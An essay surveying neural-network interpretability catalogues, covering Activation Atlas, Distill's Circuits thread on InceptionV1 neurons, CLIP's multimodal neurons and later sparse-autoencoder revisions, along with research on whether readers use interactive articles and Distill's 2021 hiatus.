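Carter and colleagues used this view to compare "grey whale" with "great white shark". One of the cells that favoured the shark looked like a baseball, and its strongest attribution was to "baseball". They proposed that the same detector responds to the red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should raise the network's score for shark. They pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger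 baseball, it changed to "baseball".

"Activation Atlas" calls this a multi-use feature. Baseball stitching and a shark's mouth look somewhat alike, unlike the cats and cars of the polysemantic neuron 4e:55. A second case involved "snorkel" and "scuba diver". Something round, shiny and metallic on the diver's side most strongly supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the locomotive detectors also respond to air tanks.

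The comparison of "frying pan" with "wok" revealed a different kind of mistake. Noodles counted as evidence for a wok, probably because the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. In an interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making*, Carter said the team had not known about this until the atlas revealed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* treats the noodles as the more interesting case because they often appear with woks but do not define them, and the same kind of association could produce unfair or biased decisions.

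Three examples are weak evidence, so "Activation Atlas" also reports a larger test, in which ten patches were pasted onto 1,000 ImageNet training images of the class in question. The patches changed the classification to the target class in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when counting only the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image. The test also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did not work merely by covering up the original object. OpenAI gives the success rate for noodles as 45%, and says that some of the patches based on multi-use features succeeded up to 93% of the time.

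This test is better evidence than the map itself. The atlas suggested that adding a certain object to an image would make the network more likely to choose a certain class, and the authors then added the object and observed the result. Two of their choices make the results look stronger. The figure of 1 in 2 gives every image several chances to change class, and the class pairs they tested resemble each other, so the network may have been easy to sway. The authors add that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that they tested only one network, and that patches designed by an optimization algorithm to fool a network are far more reliable.

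The test also leaves the explanations partly open. If pasting a baseball into a picture of a whale changes the network's label to "great white shark", something about baseballs counts towards that label. It could be the stitching, as the authors think, but the result would be the same if the network were responding to some other property of the ball. Pasting in a white ball without stitching would help to test whether the stitching matters.

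### What the projection distorts

Carter and colleagues also traced curved paths across the map of mixed4c. One runs from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Another seems to follow the number of people in the frame, from a single person to a crowd, and a third seems to follow how blurry the plants are. They warn that they drew these paths after the fact, in two dimensions, and don't know how the paths run in the original space.

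Flattening high-dimensional data distorts distances. On a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, but in a space with 512 dimensions, 513 points can. Any algorithm that flattens such a space has to put some of these points closer together than others. UMAP preserves some of the local structure, so two neighbouring cells probably contain similar activations, but a large gap between two regions may mean very little. According to the article, animals form a vague blob in mixed4a and the concepts separate into "peninsulas" by mixed4c. That may well be true of the network, but the shapes also depend on UMAP's settings, and t-SNE could give a different result. Anyone who wanted to check could measure the angles between the averages of neighbouring cells in the original space.

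The Atlas is also limited by its sample, since it contains only combinations of neurons that occur in the photographs used to build it. The training set is the right choice for an overview of what the network learned from ImageNet, but a poor one for finding out how the network reacts to unfamiliar images, because the relevant combinations may be missing from the map.

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas also shows nothing about how activations are built from individual neurons. A cell that shows a beach does not indicate which neurons produced the beach, or whether sand and water could be active separately. The later account of the car detector 4c:447 in *Zoom In* identifies the detector's parts, but it covers only one neuron.

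A more practical difficulty for a catalogue is that the cells have no permanent identifiers. Every copy of InceptionV1 has a neuron 4c:447, so one researcher can make a claim about it and another can look it up. A cell exists only for a particular sample, UMAP layout and grid, and the same subject appears in an unrelated place on the next layer's map. The Atlas works well as an overview that shows people where to look, but its individual cells are hard to cite or build on.

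### An atlas in other hands

*Activation Atlas* expressed doubt that researchers could use atlases to improve networks, since it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. Six months later, in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) successfully compared two very different networks. Both were small and trained to recognize handwritten digits. One had 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and the other 2,048, and both reached 99.0% accuracy.

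Feature visualizations of single neurons looked somewhat like digits in the narrow network but resembled nothing in the wide one, so a catalogue of the wide network's neurons would have been useless. The wide network's atlas, however, was full of clear digits. It separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, and 7s with a crossbar from plain 7s, which the narrow network's atlas did not. With colour photographs, the wide network's atlas also separated cars by colour and left-facing horses from right-facing ones.

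As with the baseball, Gilboa and Gur-Ari used a separate experiment to test a guess drawn from the atlas, that wide networks keep extra information they don't need for their original task. If so, that information should help with a new task. They trained networks of various widths to detect how far a digit had shifted sideways, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to name the digit. All the networks did about equally well on the first task, but the wider ones did much better on the second.

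## How did Distill publish catalogues of neurons?

Neurons have fixed numbers that researchers can cite, unlike the cells of the Activation Atlas. In March 2020 Distill opened a collection called Circuits, which returned to neurons and covered the same network as the atlas, InceptionV1. Six people, all by then at OpenAI, wrote its opening essay, *Zoom In*, and three of them had also worked on the atlas.

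The organizers wanted to try to understand each neuron in InceptionV1 and its connections. They considered 10,000 neurons a lot, but still manageable for a group.

### A thread instead of a paper

In this project, a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The organizers thought it natural to publish a short paper on one circuit or one small family of neurons, though they knew that this was an unusually small topic for a machine learning paper. Distill therefore tried a new format called a thread, a growing collection of short articles on one narrow subject, with critical commentary by experts in neighbouring fields and an open Slack channel. Authors could publish at an earlier stage than in an ordinary Distill article, which partly addressed the editors' worry from 2018 that their high standards made people hold back early results. Distill planned to try two threads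 and then reconsider, and admitted that the format might be terrible.

Anybody could suggest an article in the Slack channel. Earlier authors in the thread decided whether to include it, and if they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. At first, the only earlier authors were the six from OpenAI. Kent Anderson had criticized Distill in 2018 because its editors and authors were largely the same people, and this rule made a similar overlap part of the procedure. The thread's citation lists nine contributors, six of whom wrote *Zoom In*. The rule may not be the cause, since few people elsewhere had spent years studying InceptionV1.

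The Slack channel had more than 300 members in June 2020, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 600 by January 2021. But the planned commentary never appeared. The thread's index lists nine articles, the last from April 2021, and no commentaries, although it still advertises critical comments from experts.

Experts did criticize the work, but in private. In their acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pushing them in 2019 to use tuning curves, a standard tool of neuroscience, and to pay attention to families of neurons. Both became central to the thread. Although the effects of Wandell's criticism are visible, readers cannot read it or judge whether the authors answered all of it. *Curve Circuits* doesn't list any public reviews either, so readers got neither the usual reviews nor the commentary.

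### Is a list of descriptions science?

*Zoom In* also defends this kind of research against the criticism that it is too qualitative. Olah and colleagues point out that the microscope languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was also qualitative, and it changed biology.

Olah and colleagues make three speculative claims about neural networks, modelled on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network, the second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Schwann's own third claim, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues mention this because they think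 it is useful to state a bold claim clearly even if it may be false.

Universality matters most for a catalogue because it would let researchers build a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for many networks. Without it, they would have to start again with every new model, and InceptionV1 was already six years old. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other family of features in several image classifiers, but had not yet compared the networks systematically.

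The comparison with Hooke shows that qualitative work can be important, but it is weak evidence that this work is important, because people remember the drawings that led to discoveries and forget the rest.

The essay's other defence is better. Olah and colleagues proposed to treat a network like an organism in biology and make claims about it that could turn out false, while other researchers wanted to evaluate such work with benchmarks or test whether it helps users. Under this proposal, somebody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. This standard suits a catalogue, where each entry makes a small claim that someone could test. But an untested entry gains no support from being testable, and a catalogue of a thousand neurons will contain many untested entries.

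### 1,056 neurons in five layers

The same six authors published the thread's second article in April 2020. It is an overview of "early vision", their name for the first five layers of InceptionV1. It grew out of Olah's private project of spending at least a little time on every neuron in the network. They compare the work to the story that Mendeleev found the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them. The cards may be a legend, but the authors think organizing things can be valuable even before a theory explains the arrangement.

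The appendix to *Feature Visualization* had already shown pictures of the neurons in two of these layers and all the later ones. The overview sorts its neurons into families and describes how they connect. A neuron family is a group of neurons that seem to detect variants of the same thing, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same shape at different angles.

| Layer | Neurons | Examples of what they detect | Share of the previous layer that a click shows |
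|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | edges, colour contrasts | (input is the image) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | edges, regardless of which side is dark | 78% |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners | 78% |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, small circles, absence of colour | 26% |
| mixed3b | 480 | boundaries of objects, spirals, fur, crude heads | 20% |

The overview explains how some families come about. A neuron in the first layer detects an edge only in a certain position and with the dark side on a certain side, such as the left. These neurons usually come in pairs that are negatives of each other, so a neuron in the second layer that adds up both members of a pair responds to the edge whichever side is dark. Almost all of the large weights into a black-and-white detector in mixed3a are negative and come from colour detectors, so it is active when no colour detector is.

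A family's name usually describes what activates its neurons, but the network may use them for something else. The triangle detectors in mixed3a respond to triangles, but later layers often seem to use them just to detect several edges at once.

The overview shows each neuron as its feature visualization instead of a hard-to-remember number. The picture again serves as a variable name, and the authors stress that it doesn't capture everything the neuron does. A slide in Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) illustrates their goal with lines of code such as "is_curve = ???" and "is_car = ???". To fill in the question marks, a researcher first has to understand the neurons correctly and then the weights between them. If a neuron in conv2d2 is misnamed, every explanation in mixed3a that relies on that name is therefore wrong too.

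Researchers named the neurons after looking at feature visualizations, dataset examples and the connections to neighbouring layers. They compared their labels with those from the automatic method behind MIT CSAIL's table, which matches neurons to labelled regions of photographs. In mixed3b, the automatic method often linked what looked like a curve or boundary detector weakly to some object. It matched unit 372 most closely with cats, whereas the researchers think the neuron detects whiskers that point left. Both labels fit the photographs, since most whiskers in photographs belong to cats, but only the whisker label describes something that a neuron so early in the network could plausibly detect.

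When readers click on a neuron, they see its weights to the 50 neurons in the previous layer that it is most strongly connected to, and to the 50 in the next layer. The authors offer this to anyone who suspects them of cherry-picking. It is a safeguard because a fixed rule selects the connections, so the authors cannot leave out a large weight that contradicts their explanation. The rule ranks each pair of neurons by the square root of the sum of the squares of the weights between them, one for each position.

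As the table above shows, 50 connections cover most of the previous layer for a neuron in conv2d1, but a fifth of it for one in mixed3b. The mixed3b neuron's other 206 connections are individually weaker, though they could matter in combination. Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors far more closely than anything else, yet they acknowledge that even these have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

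The paper also provides the whole classification as five JSON files, one per layer. Other programs can read these files, so researchers can reuse the list of families without copying it from a web page by hand.

The authors wrote that they suspected some of the families were "real", while others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. In mixed3b, many neurons seemed to be on the way to detecting some part of an animal but still responded to much else. Some neurons would soon get their own articles, while many others had received only a few minutes of attention. At five minutes each, going through all 1,056 neurons would take 88 hours, less than Distill's authors typically spent on explaining a single idea.

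### Ten neurons and several months

The most thorough study in the thread covers a family of ten neurons in mixed3b that detect curves. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect anything meaningful, although nearly everyone accepted that some neurons in the first layer detect edges. Curves were a modest step beyond edges, and they are easy to draw on a computer for experiments. Nick Cammarata, who led the work, and his colleagues expected it to take a week, but it took months, and they split the results over several articles.

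They began by taking apart the phrase "curve detector", which combines several claims:

- Curves cause the neuron to activate, as opposed to something that merely tends to appear along with curves.
- The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- It has no second, unrelated function.
- The neurons of the family together cover every orientation.

Many of the photographs that activate neuron 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so on that evidence alone it could be a clock detector. The team calculated which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to each activation, generated a picture from those contributions, and found curves in it.

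For another test, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups (curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and unrelated images) without seeing how strongly each had activated 3b:379. The images with strong activations turned out to be curves. But the neuron is active in about 11% of cases, and then usually only weakly. Cammarata had labelled a fixed number of images from each range of activations. When the team scaled his results up to the whole of ImageNet, they estimated that most curves produced weak activations or none.

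The team responded by weighting each activation by its size, so that one activation of 100 counts as much as a hundred activations of 1. Curves and imperfect curves then made up 55% of the neuron's total output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. This is partly plausible, because Cammarata began to see after-images after looking at hundreds of curves and could no longer trust his eye for faint ones. But 45% is a lot to attribute to these causes, and this test alone would not have settled the question.

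The drawn curves are more convincing because they contain no clocks or other objects that could explain the neurons' response. The team generated simple images of curves with every combination of orientation and radius, and the best ones raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. When the team started from a sharp angle and gradually rounded it into an arc, the activation rose with each step. The team also found that barely visible changes to a curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are more fragile than their name suggests.

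Cammarata and colleagues then ran the kind of test that *Zoom In* had called for. They built a small artificial network and set its weights by hand according to their explanation of how the curve detectors work. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded approximately like the original curve detectors, which suggests that the explanation hadn't missed a major ingredient.

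Months of work on curves had confirmed the team's first impression, which reassured them about the rest of the catalogue. That is encouraging, though they chose curves partly because curves are easy to study.

High-low frequency detectors are a better test of cataloguing because nobody was looking for them. While going through the early layers systematically, the team found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurry areas on the other. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) worked out that these neurons help the next layer find the boundaries of objects, since an object in focus against a blurred background produces this pattern. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b most strongly connected to them, eight take part in detecting boundaries.

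Schubert and colleagues also found similar high-low frequency detectors in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. This is the thread's best evidence for universality, and the team would probably have missed it if they had only studied neurons they already expected to find. But the fifteen high-low frequency detectors and the ten curve detectors make up only about 2% of the 1,056 neurons in the overview.

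Extra study doesn't always make a label more certain. Neuron 4a:406, one layer later, seemed to detect upward curves but had puzzling responses at two other angles. Dataset examples suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Whether to file it under curves or tableware is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata's team used the neuron as an example of how subjective such work can be.

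### A catalogue of people, places and moods

In March 2021 Distill published a catalogue of neurons in a very different network, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Gabriel Goh, the author of the momentum article, led the work. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) was a full article outside the Circuits thread, and it lists three anonymous reviews.

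Some neurons in CLIP respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. Neuron 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues grouped selected neurons from the last layer of four CLIP models into families such as regions, people, emotions, holidays and brands. They labeled each neuron by hand after looking at hundreds of images that activate it. The neurons in the article's figure link to OpenAI Microscope, a separate website with entries for every neuron in one of the models, so the article did not have to show them all.

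The examples in a selective tour may not be typical, so Goh and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 neurons. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable and nine polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and they could not make sense of the other three. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is wide, from 64% to 88%. They also made the judgements themselves. Even so, a random sample takes little work to add to any catalogue, and readers can learn far more from it than from a page of good examples.

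*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* looks closely at a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories. Among images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. Images that activated it less strongly included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The article compares such a neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak, so the one-word label in the catalogue describes only the strongest association.

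Entries like these also suggested experiments. OpenAI reports that neuron 1330, which it labels "finance", responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". The researchers used that text to make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. Like the baseball on the whale, this tested a prediction based on the catalogue. The list also revealed unpleasant associations, including a "Middle East" neuron linked to terrorism.

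Even a catalogue that described every neuron would leave out knowledge that a model stores in combinations of neurons. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell that their own holiday-style snapshots were taken in San Francisco, and could sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. But they could not find a San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They concluded that the model must store this knowledge in some combination of neurons.

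### How the list of 2020 has aged

The early vision overview had the same problem. It acknowledged polysemantic neurons but could not fit them into families. It could not categorize neuron 44 in conv2d1, and it described neuron 359 in mixed3b as a "double curve" detector because that neuron responds to curves in two very different directions.

When Cammarata's team plotted the response of the curve detectors in every direction around a circle, the figure also showed two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team thought that the double curve detectors helped to fill these gaps.

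Four years later, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. The autoencoders had more possible features than there were neurons, by a factor of two in conv2d0, four in the next two layers and eight in the last two. The first three layers thus had 1,152 possible features in place of 320 neurons. In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton covered only one of the parallel branches into which InceptionV1 divides each layer.

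Gorton repeated the 2020 experiment with drawn curves. Some of her features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in directions those neurons did not cover. InceptionV1 had already been detecting these curves through combinations of neurons that researchers could not find by examining one neuron at a time. The catalogue had correctly described individual neurons but wrongly implied that they were the whole family of curve detectors.

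Several other entries changed as well:

| Neuron | In the 2020 overview | Gorton's features |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1, 44 | no category | brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrast, edges |
| mixed3b, 359 | double curve detector | two single curve detectors and a remaining double one |

Schubert and colleagues presented neuron 376 in mixed3b as one of four examples of an object boundary detector. Gorton later found that it prefers boundaries with fur on one side, and her autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. The earlier label was roughly correct but did not include this distinction.

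Gorton calls her paper a very early report and presents its examples without a systematic test of how representative they are. She also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 for another programming framework differed slightly from the original, which significantly changed its behaviour. She had to correct the copy first, because the 2020 catalogue is valid only for the exact network it describes.

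Nobody seems to have revised the 2020 list to include any of this. Distill asked readers to report mistakes on GitHub, where the article on curve detectors was last changed in January 2023, more than a year before Gorton's paper. Many unrelated Distill articles changed in the same few months, which suggests the change was routine maintenance. The corrections appeared as a separate paper with its own numbering. This is normal in science, but it does not fit the thread's description of itself as a "living document".

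Other researchers have since tried different ways to divide polysemantic neurons. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (O'Mahony, 2023) grouped the images that activate a neuron. For a neuron that responds to peacocks and vans, this method produced two clusters. The 2025 study of branches in InceptionV1 extended the use of sparse autoencoders to later layers.

Researchers building a new catalogue with these methods would have to decide how many entries it should have, because the number of features depends partly on their settings, whereas the number of neurons in a layer is fixed. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps most features inactive, the leftover double curve feature shrank and the two single ones grew, so an entry in a catalogue made with one setting might barely exist in a catalogue made with another. O'Mahony's method has a similar setting, a threshold for how different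 two groups of images must be to count as separate. For one neuron, any threshold between about 16 and 28 gives two clusters, and a threshold of 15 gives three.

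## Do readers use interactive figures and learn more from them?

In the 2020 overview of InceptionV1, readers had to click on a neuron to see its weights. Much of the evidence on whether readers click, and whether they learn more when they do, comes from journalism and education. In September 2020 Distill published a survey of this research by Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen, Jeffrey Heer and Polo Chau. They studied more than sixty interactive articles and tried to connect the techniques they found with research on learning. Conlen (2021) reprinted the survey in his doctoral dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, with still images in place of its moving figures.

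### Five claimed benefits

Hohman and colleagues claim that interactive articles have five benefits, one of which is connecting people with data. For example, a New York Times graphic shows the economic fortunes of 10,000 men who grew up in rich families, with a moving mark for each man. The argument for such graphics is that people who find a page attractive tend to like its content more and spend longer on it, and both time and mood predict how much people learn. Each step relies on separate research, so the whole argument is less certain than any one step.

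The second benefit, making systems playful, covers figures in which readers run a simulation. In *Parable of the Polygons*, readers carry out a simple procedure by hand and find that slight personal biases are enough to segregate a whole population. Goh's sliders for momentum are another example.

Prompting self-reflection means asking readers to commit to an answer before they see the right one. In the New York Times's "You Draw It" charts, readers draw the rest of a trend line and then see the real one. Personalizing reading can be as simple as starting a global warming chart from the reader's birthplace and birth year. Hohman and colleagues also list breaking a lesson into small pieces that people take at their own pace, though a book with short chapters does that too.

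The remaining benefit is reducing cognitive load, which means limiting how much a reader has to take in at once. Of the benefits, it is the most relevant to catalogues, which contain far more than anyone can take in.

### Overview first, details on demand

The usual advice for reducing the load comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom Langer and Zeiller (2017) quote as saying "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". In a catalogue of neurons, the overview could be a page of neuron families, each with a row of small pictures. Readers could then zoom and filter to the part they care about, such as the curve detectors in mixed3b, and select a neuron to see details such as its dataset examples and strongest weights.

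The Activation Atlas supports the first two steps very well but offers little for the third, because readers can't trace its cells back to neurons.

Details on demand often take the form of a tooltip, a small box that appears when the mouse rests on an item. Conlen considers the technique particularly useful when people can inspect single items while still seeing the whole. Wikipedia does this with cards that preview a linked page. A link to a separate website, like those from the CLIP article to OpenAI Microscope, takes the reader away from the overview.

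Conlen supports this benefit mainly with examples of the technique in use. For a catalogue, though, lack of space is reason enough to use the technique. The 2020 overview had up to 100 connections to show for each of 1,056 neurons, or about 100,000 in total, far too many for one page.

### What visitors did with three articles

Large publishers seldom share data on what their readers do, so Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) put three interactive articles online and logged the visits for *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*. The articles explained musical rhythm, guitar tuning, and dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes UMAP. Conlen had co-written two of them.

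All three articles used Idyll, a language Conlen had designed for interactive articles. Moving a slider or pressing a button in Idyll usually changes a named variable, so a record of the variables is enough to reconstruct what each visitor did. The authors posted links to the articles on Twitter and on forums such as Reddit and Hacker News. The articles had about 72,000 sessions in total, and the table covers those on desktop computers.

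| Article | Desktop sessions | Median time on page | Reached the end | A popular control | A less popular one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* | 4,456 | 86 seconds | 73% | drawings that play a rhythm (75% of readers) | words in the text that play it (54%) |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | 3,170 | 116 seconds | 76% | artworks that show details (median 4 uses) | slider (median 0 uses) |
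| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | 27,603 | 78 seconds | 45% | guitar strings (median 22 plucks) | adjusting the beat frequency (2% of readers) |

Only a quarter of the desktop visits to the dimensionality reduction article lasted longer than about six and a half minutes. This strengthens the doubt about the break-even rule, that many visitors to a web article save little time by reading it.

Readers were much more likely to use controls that were central to an article. Most visitors to the guitar article plucked the strings, but only 14% played an example of beat frequencies, a more advanced topic. The dimensionality reduction article ended with buttons that revealed details of three algorithms. Of the readers who got that far, 41% clicked none of them and so missed part of the text. Only about 15% of all readers clicked a button and then examined the picture it had redrawn.

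The slider in the same article did even worse. Before seeing the data, one of the article's authors said that a button might have been better if the slider's values fell into two groups. They more or less did, since many readers never touched the slider and many others dragged it all the way to the other end. Only about 5% went back and forth between moving the slider and inspecting the artworks, which was the way to find out what the slider did.

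A small group of readers was very active, which the averages don't show. The researchers turned each visit into a list of numbers, including the time spent on each section and the number of times each variable changed, and mapped the visits with UMAP. They found "super tuners", who spent most of their visit on the guitar, and people who read the dimensionality reduction article several times, but no sharp boundaries between types of reader.

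Visitors on phones spent 23 to 52% as long on the articles as those on desktops and used fewer of the controls, but many still read the text. Conlen and his colleagues therefore advise designers to make sure readers can follow the story without touching anything. Victor gave the same advice in 2011.

### Do they learn more?

The logs don't show whether readers learned anything. To find out, researchers would have to test people, ideally by giving one group an interactive article and another a static one with the same content. Matching the content is easy to get wrong. Conlen cites research on animation that concluded many apparent gains in learning may have come from differences in content between the animated and static versions. A fair test of Goh's slider would compare it with still pictures at a few well-chosen settings, similar to the Toronto slides.

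Conlen reports that Kim and colleagues improved people's recall of data by using charts that had them predict it before seeing it. Also showing people what others had guessed did not clearly help. In an interview for Storybench's *How interactive, visual storytelling helps readers better retain information* (2020), Hohman described the boost from "You Draw It" charts as moderate and acknowledged there was not much research on interactive articles themselves.

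Even this result may owe little to the interactive figure. Hohman and colleagues attribute it to the self-explanation effect, in which people learn more when they have to explain the material to themselves. A writer can also ask readers to guess in print, but can't hide the answer as well.

Other studies compared layouts. McKenna and colleagues found that people preferred articles they could step or scroll through over static ones, but did not find a significant difference in engagement between stepping and scrolling. Zhi and colleagues found that people did better on comprehension tasks with a slideshow than with a long scrolling page. Both teams tested people on desktop computers.

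Research on multimedia learning often finds much larger effects. Its basic principle is that people learn better from words and pictures together than from either alone, and in many studies the combination greatly improves their ability to apply what they have learned. But static papers can also have pictures, so the evidence is better for some components of interactive articles than for the controls that make them interactive. In 2021, Conlen still described the direct evidence for the effectiveness of interactive articles as limited.

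### The 85% who didn't click

Many designers had already concluded that readers ignore interactive figures. Much of the support for this came from Gregor Aisch, a graphics editor at the New York Times. According to the data visualization site FlowingData, he said in a talk that only 10 to 15% of readers who visited an interactive graphic clicked on anything.

The designer Dominikus Baur repeated the number in his own talk. Brandknew's *The Problem With Interactive Graphics*, an article about Baur's talk, restated it in two ways, saying that readers interact with 10 to 15% of the graphics and that 85% of visitors ignore interactive graphics altogether. These are different claims, since the first is about a share of graphics and the second about a share of visitors. Someone who doesn't click may also have studied a graphic closely.

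Aisch (2017), in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, explained that the 15% figure came from measuring how many readers clicked on a prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015. The other 85% didn't press the button, but they hadn't ignored the graphics.

Archie Tse, the newspaper's deputy graphics editor, also had doubts about interactive graphics, which he explained in a talk called *Why We Are Doing Fewer Interactives*. According to The Mario Blog, he said readers had not been getting to all the content in the steppers, tabs and sliders that the newspaper used to make more often. "Readers just want to scroll," he said. Storybench's *What history can tell us about the future of interactive journalism* (2016) presented Aisch and Tse as representing two directions in the field, with Aisch calling for work that gets its value from being interactive. Zhi's results suggest that readers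 don't necessarily understand more by scrolling, though Tse may well have been right about what they want.

Conlen complains that the Times's statement became a rule of thumb, so designers may be choosing worse presentations because of an anecdote. In his own logs, 85% of desktop readers of *Beat Basics* used the controls that play the rhythms. The comparison is a little unfair to the Times, since *Beat Basics* was entirely about sound and some of its readers came from a music education forum. Still, both results fit Aisch's own advice to show crucial information without requiring a click and to use interaction for the rest.

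Aisch gave three examples of how the rest can be useful. The first was a graphic of election results for right-wing and far-right parties in 20 European countries. Its main message was visible at once, and tooltips added the party names and vote shares. Readers from many countries checked these details and found so many errors that the graphic set a record for corrections. Aisch was confident that nobody would have spotted the errors without the tooltips.

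This is the best argument for a catalogue of neurons, because a few readers are enough to find a mistake. But people knew the parties in their own country before they opened the graphic, whereas nobody knows beforehand what neuron 372 in mixed3b detects. Readers of a catalogue have to judge a label from the evidence on the page or run the network themselves, and Gorton's corrections to the 2020 list came from new experiments.

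In his second example, the Times had far more charts of opinion polls on American presidents than would fit on the page. To avoid cherry-picking, the team chose which charts to show by a fixed rule and added arrows so that readers could browse the rest. The early vision overview also chose which connections to show by a rule, but it had no arrows for browsing the weaker ones.

The third example was a calculator for the 2016 Republican primaries. It simulated 100 random outcomes under each state's rules, based on an estimate of each candidate's average results. The calculator comes close to Victor's ideal because readers could change the estimates with sliders. An equivalent figure for the car detector 4c:447 would let readers remove its connection to the window detector and see which photographs it stops responding to.

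### What counts as success in a catalogue

The click debate concerned readers who came for a story. *Four Recent Developments in News Graphics* describes later news graphics in which the interaction is the story, such as the New York Times's calculator for whether to rent or buy a home, which is useless until the reader enters data. A catalogue is similar. Few people will read 1,056 entries in order, and a visitor who opens one entry and leaves may have found what they wanted.

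Most of the usual measurements therefore mean something different in a catalogue. A long visit suggests interest in an article, but in a catalogue it may mean that the reader can't find the right neuron. Recall is a sensible goal for a chart about family income, whereas people use a catalogue so that they don't have to remember that unit 4b:237 detects windows. Enjoyment is welcome in both, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right.

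Finding an entry and judging whether its label is correct matter more to a researcher. An experimenter could test the first by timing people as they look for a whisker detector, once with an interactive page and once with a plain searchable table. I wouldn't bet on the interactive page being faster in every case. Testing the second would require an experiment that includes some wrong labels. Neither experiment would need many participants, and both would compare the catalogue with an alternative, which wasn't possible with the logs of the three articles.

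### Tools made for thinking

Andy Matuschak, who helped make interactive number toys at the online school Khan Academy, has a different objection to interactive articles. In his notes, he grants that their figures are often more interesting than ordinary text and make the author easier to understand. But he thinks readers rarely come away with anything they can think with, because authors design these figures to get a point across. In his view, even the sandbox that many authors put at the end of an article rarely leads to anything interesting, because they made it for the same purpose.

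He thinks powerful environments usually arise as by-products of projects with their own purposes. His example is the Mathematica notebook, a document in which people carry out calculations. People use it mainly to work on hard problems and secondarily to explain the results to others. His objection applies to Goh's momentum article, which has a fixed error surface.

Catalogues of neurons do better on this test. The researchers who described InceptionV1 needed feature visualizations, dataset examples and displays of weights for their own work, and much of what they published showed the same material. If they also use the published pages every day, they will notice a wrong label or a broken link sooner than most visitors. Errors are less likely to be noticed on a page that its authors no longer use, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have revised the 2020 list.

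Daily use also changes the break-even calculation. If six researchers each look up 20 neurons a day, and a better interface saves them 30 seconds per lookup, together they save an hour a day. The team would recover the 180 hours that go into a heavily edited Distill article in 180 working days, even if nobody else opened the catalogue.

But a page that suits its authors may still baffle newcomers. After years with InceptionV1, a researcher can recognize a curve detector at a glance, while a newcomer sees a swirl of grey. Matuschak describes this problem with Cantor, the set of number blocks he worked on at Khan Academy. Cantor was designed for open-ended exploration, and when the team put the blocks into an article as figures, they had to add recorded demonstrations and voice-overs to explain anything with them.

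Amit Patel, who cites Matuschak's objection, adapts his Red Blob Games tutorials to readers who arrive with a problem to solve. He usually opens with a simplified problem so that they can see whether it matches theirs. Readers of his guide to hexagonal grids have many different problems, so he wants a table of contents to come first there. Readers of a neuron catalogue also arrive with many different questions, so a good index may help them more than a good introduction.

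## Why did Distill stop publishing in 2021?

By 2021, Distill's volunteer editors were exhausted. They did much of the work of building interactive figures on top of their regular jobs, and a figure took just as long to build even if most visitors never used it. On 2 July 2021, Distill announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might last indefinitely.

During the hiatus, Distill could still publish articles already under review and add to existing threads, and the editors kept the option of publishing commentary in limited cases. The template remained free for anyone to use, and writers could publish the result themselves or submit it to VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI. The most recent articles in Distill's index, listed above the hiatus notice, are two introductions to graph neural networks (networks that process data such as molecules or social connections).

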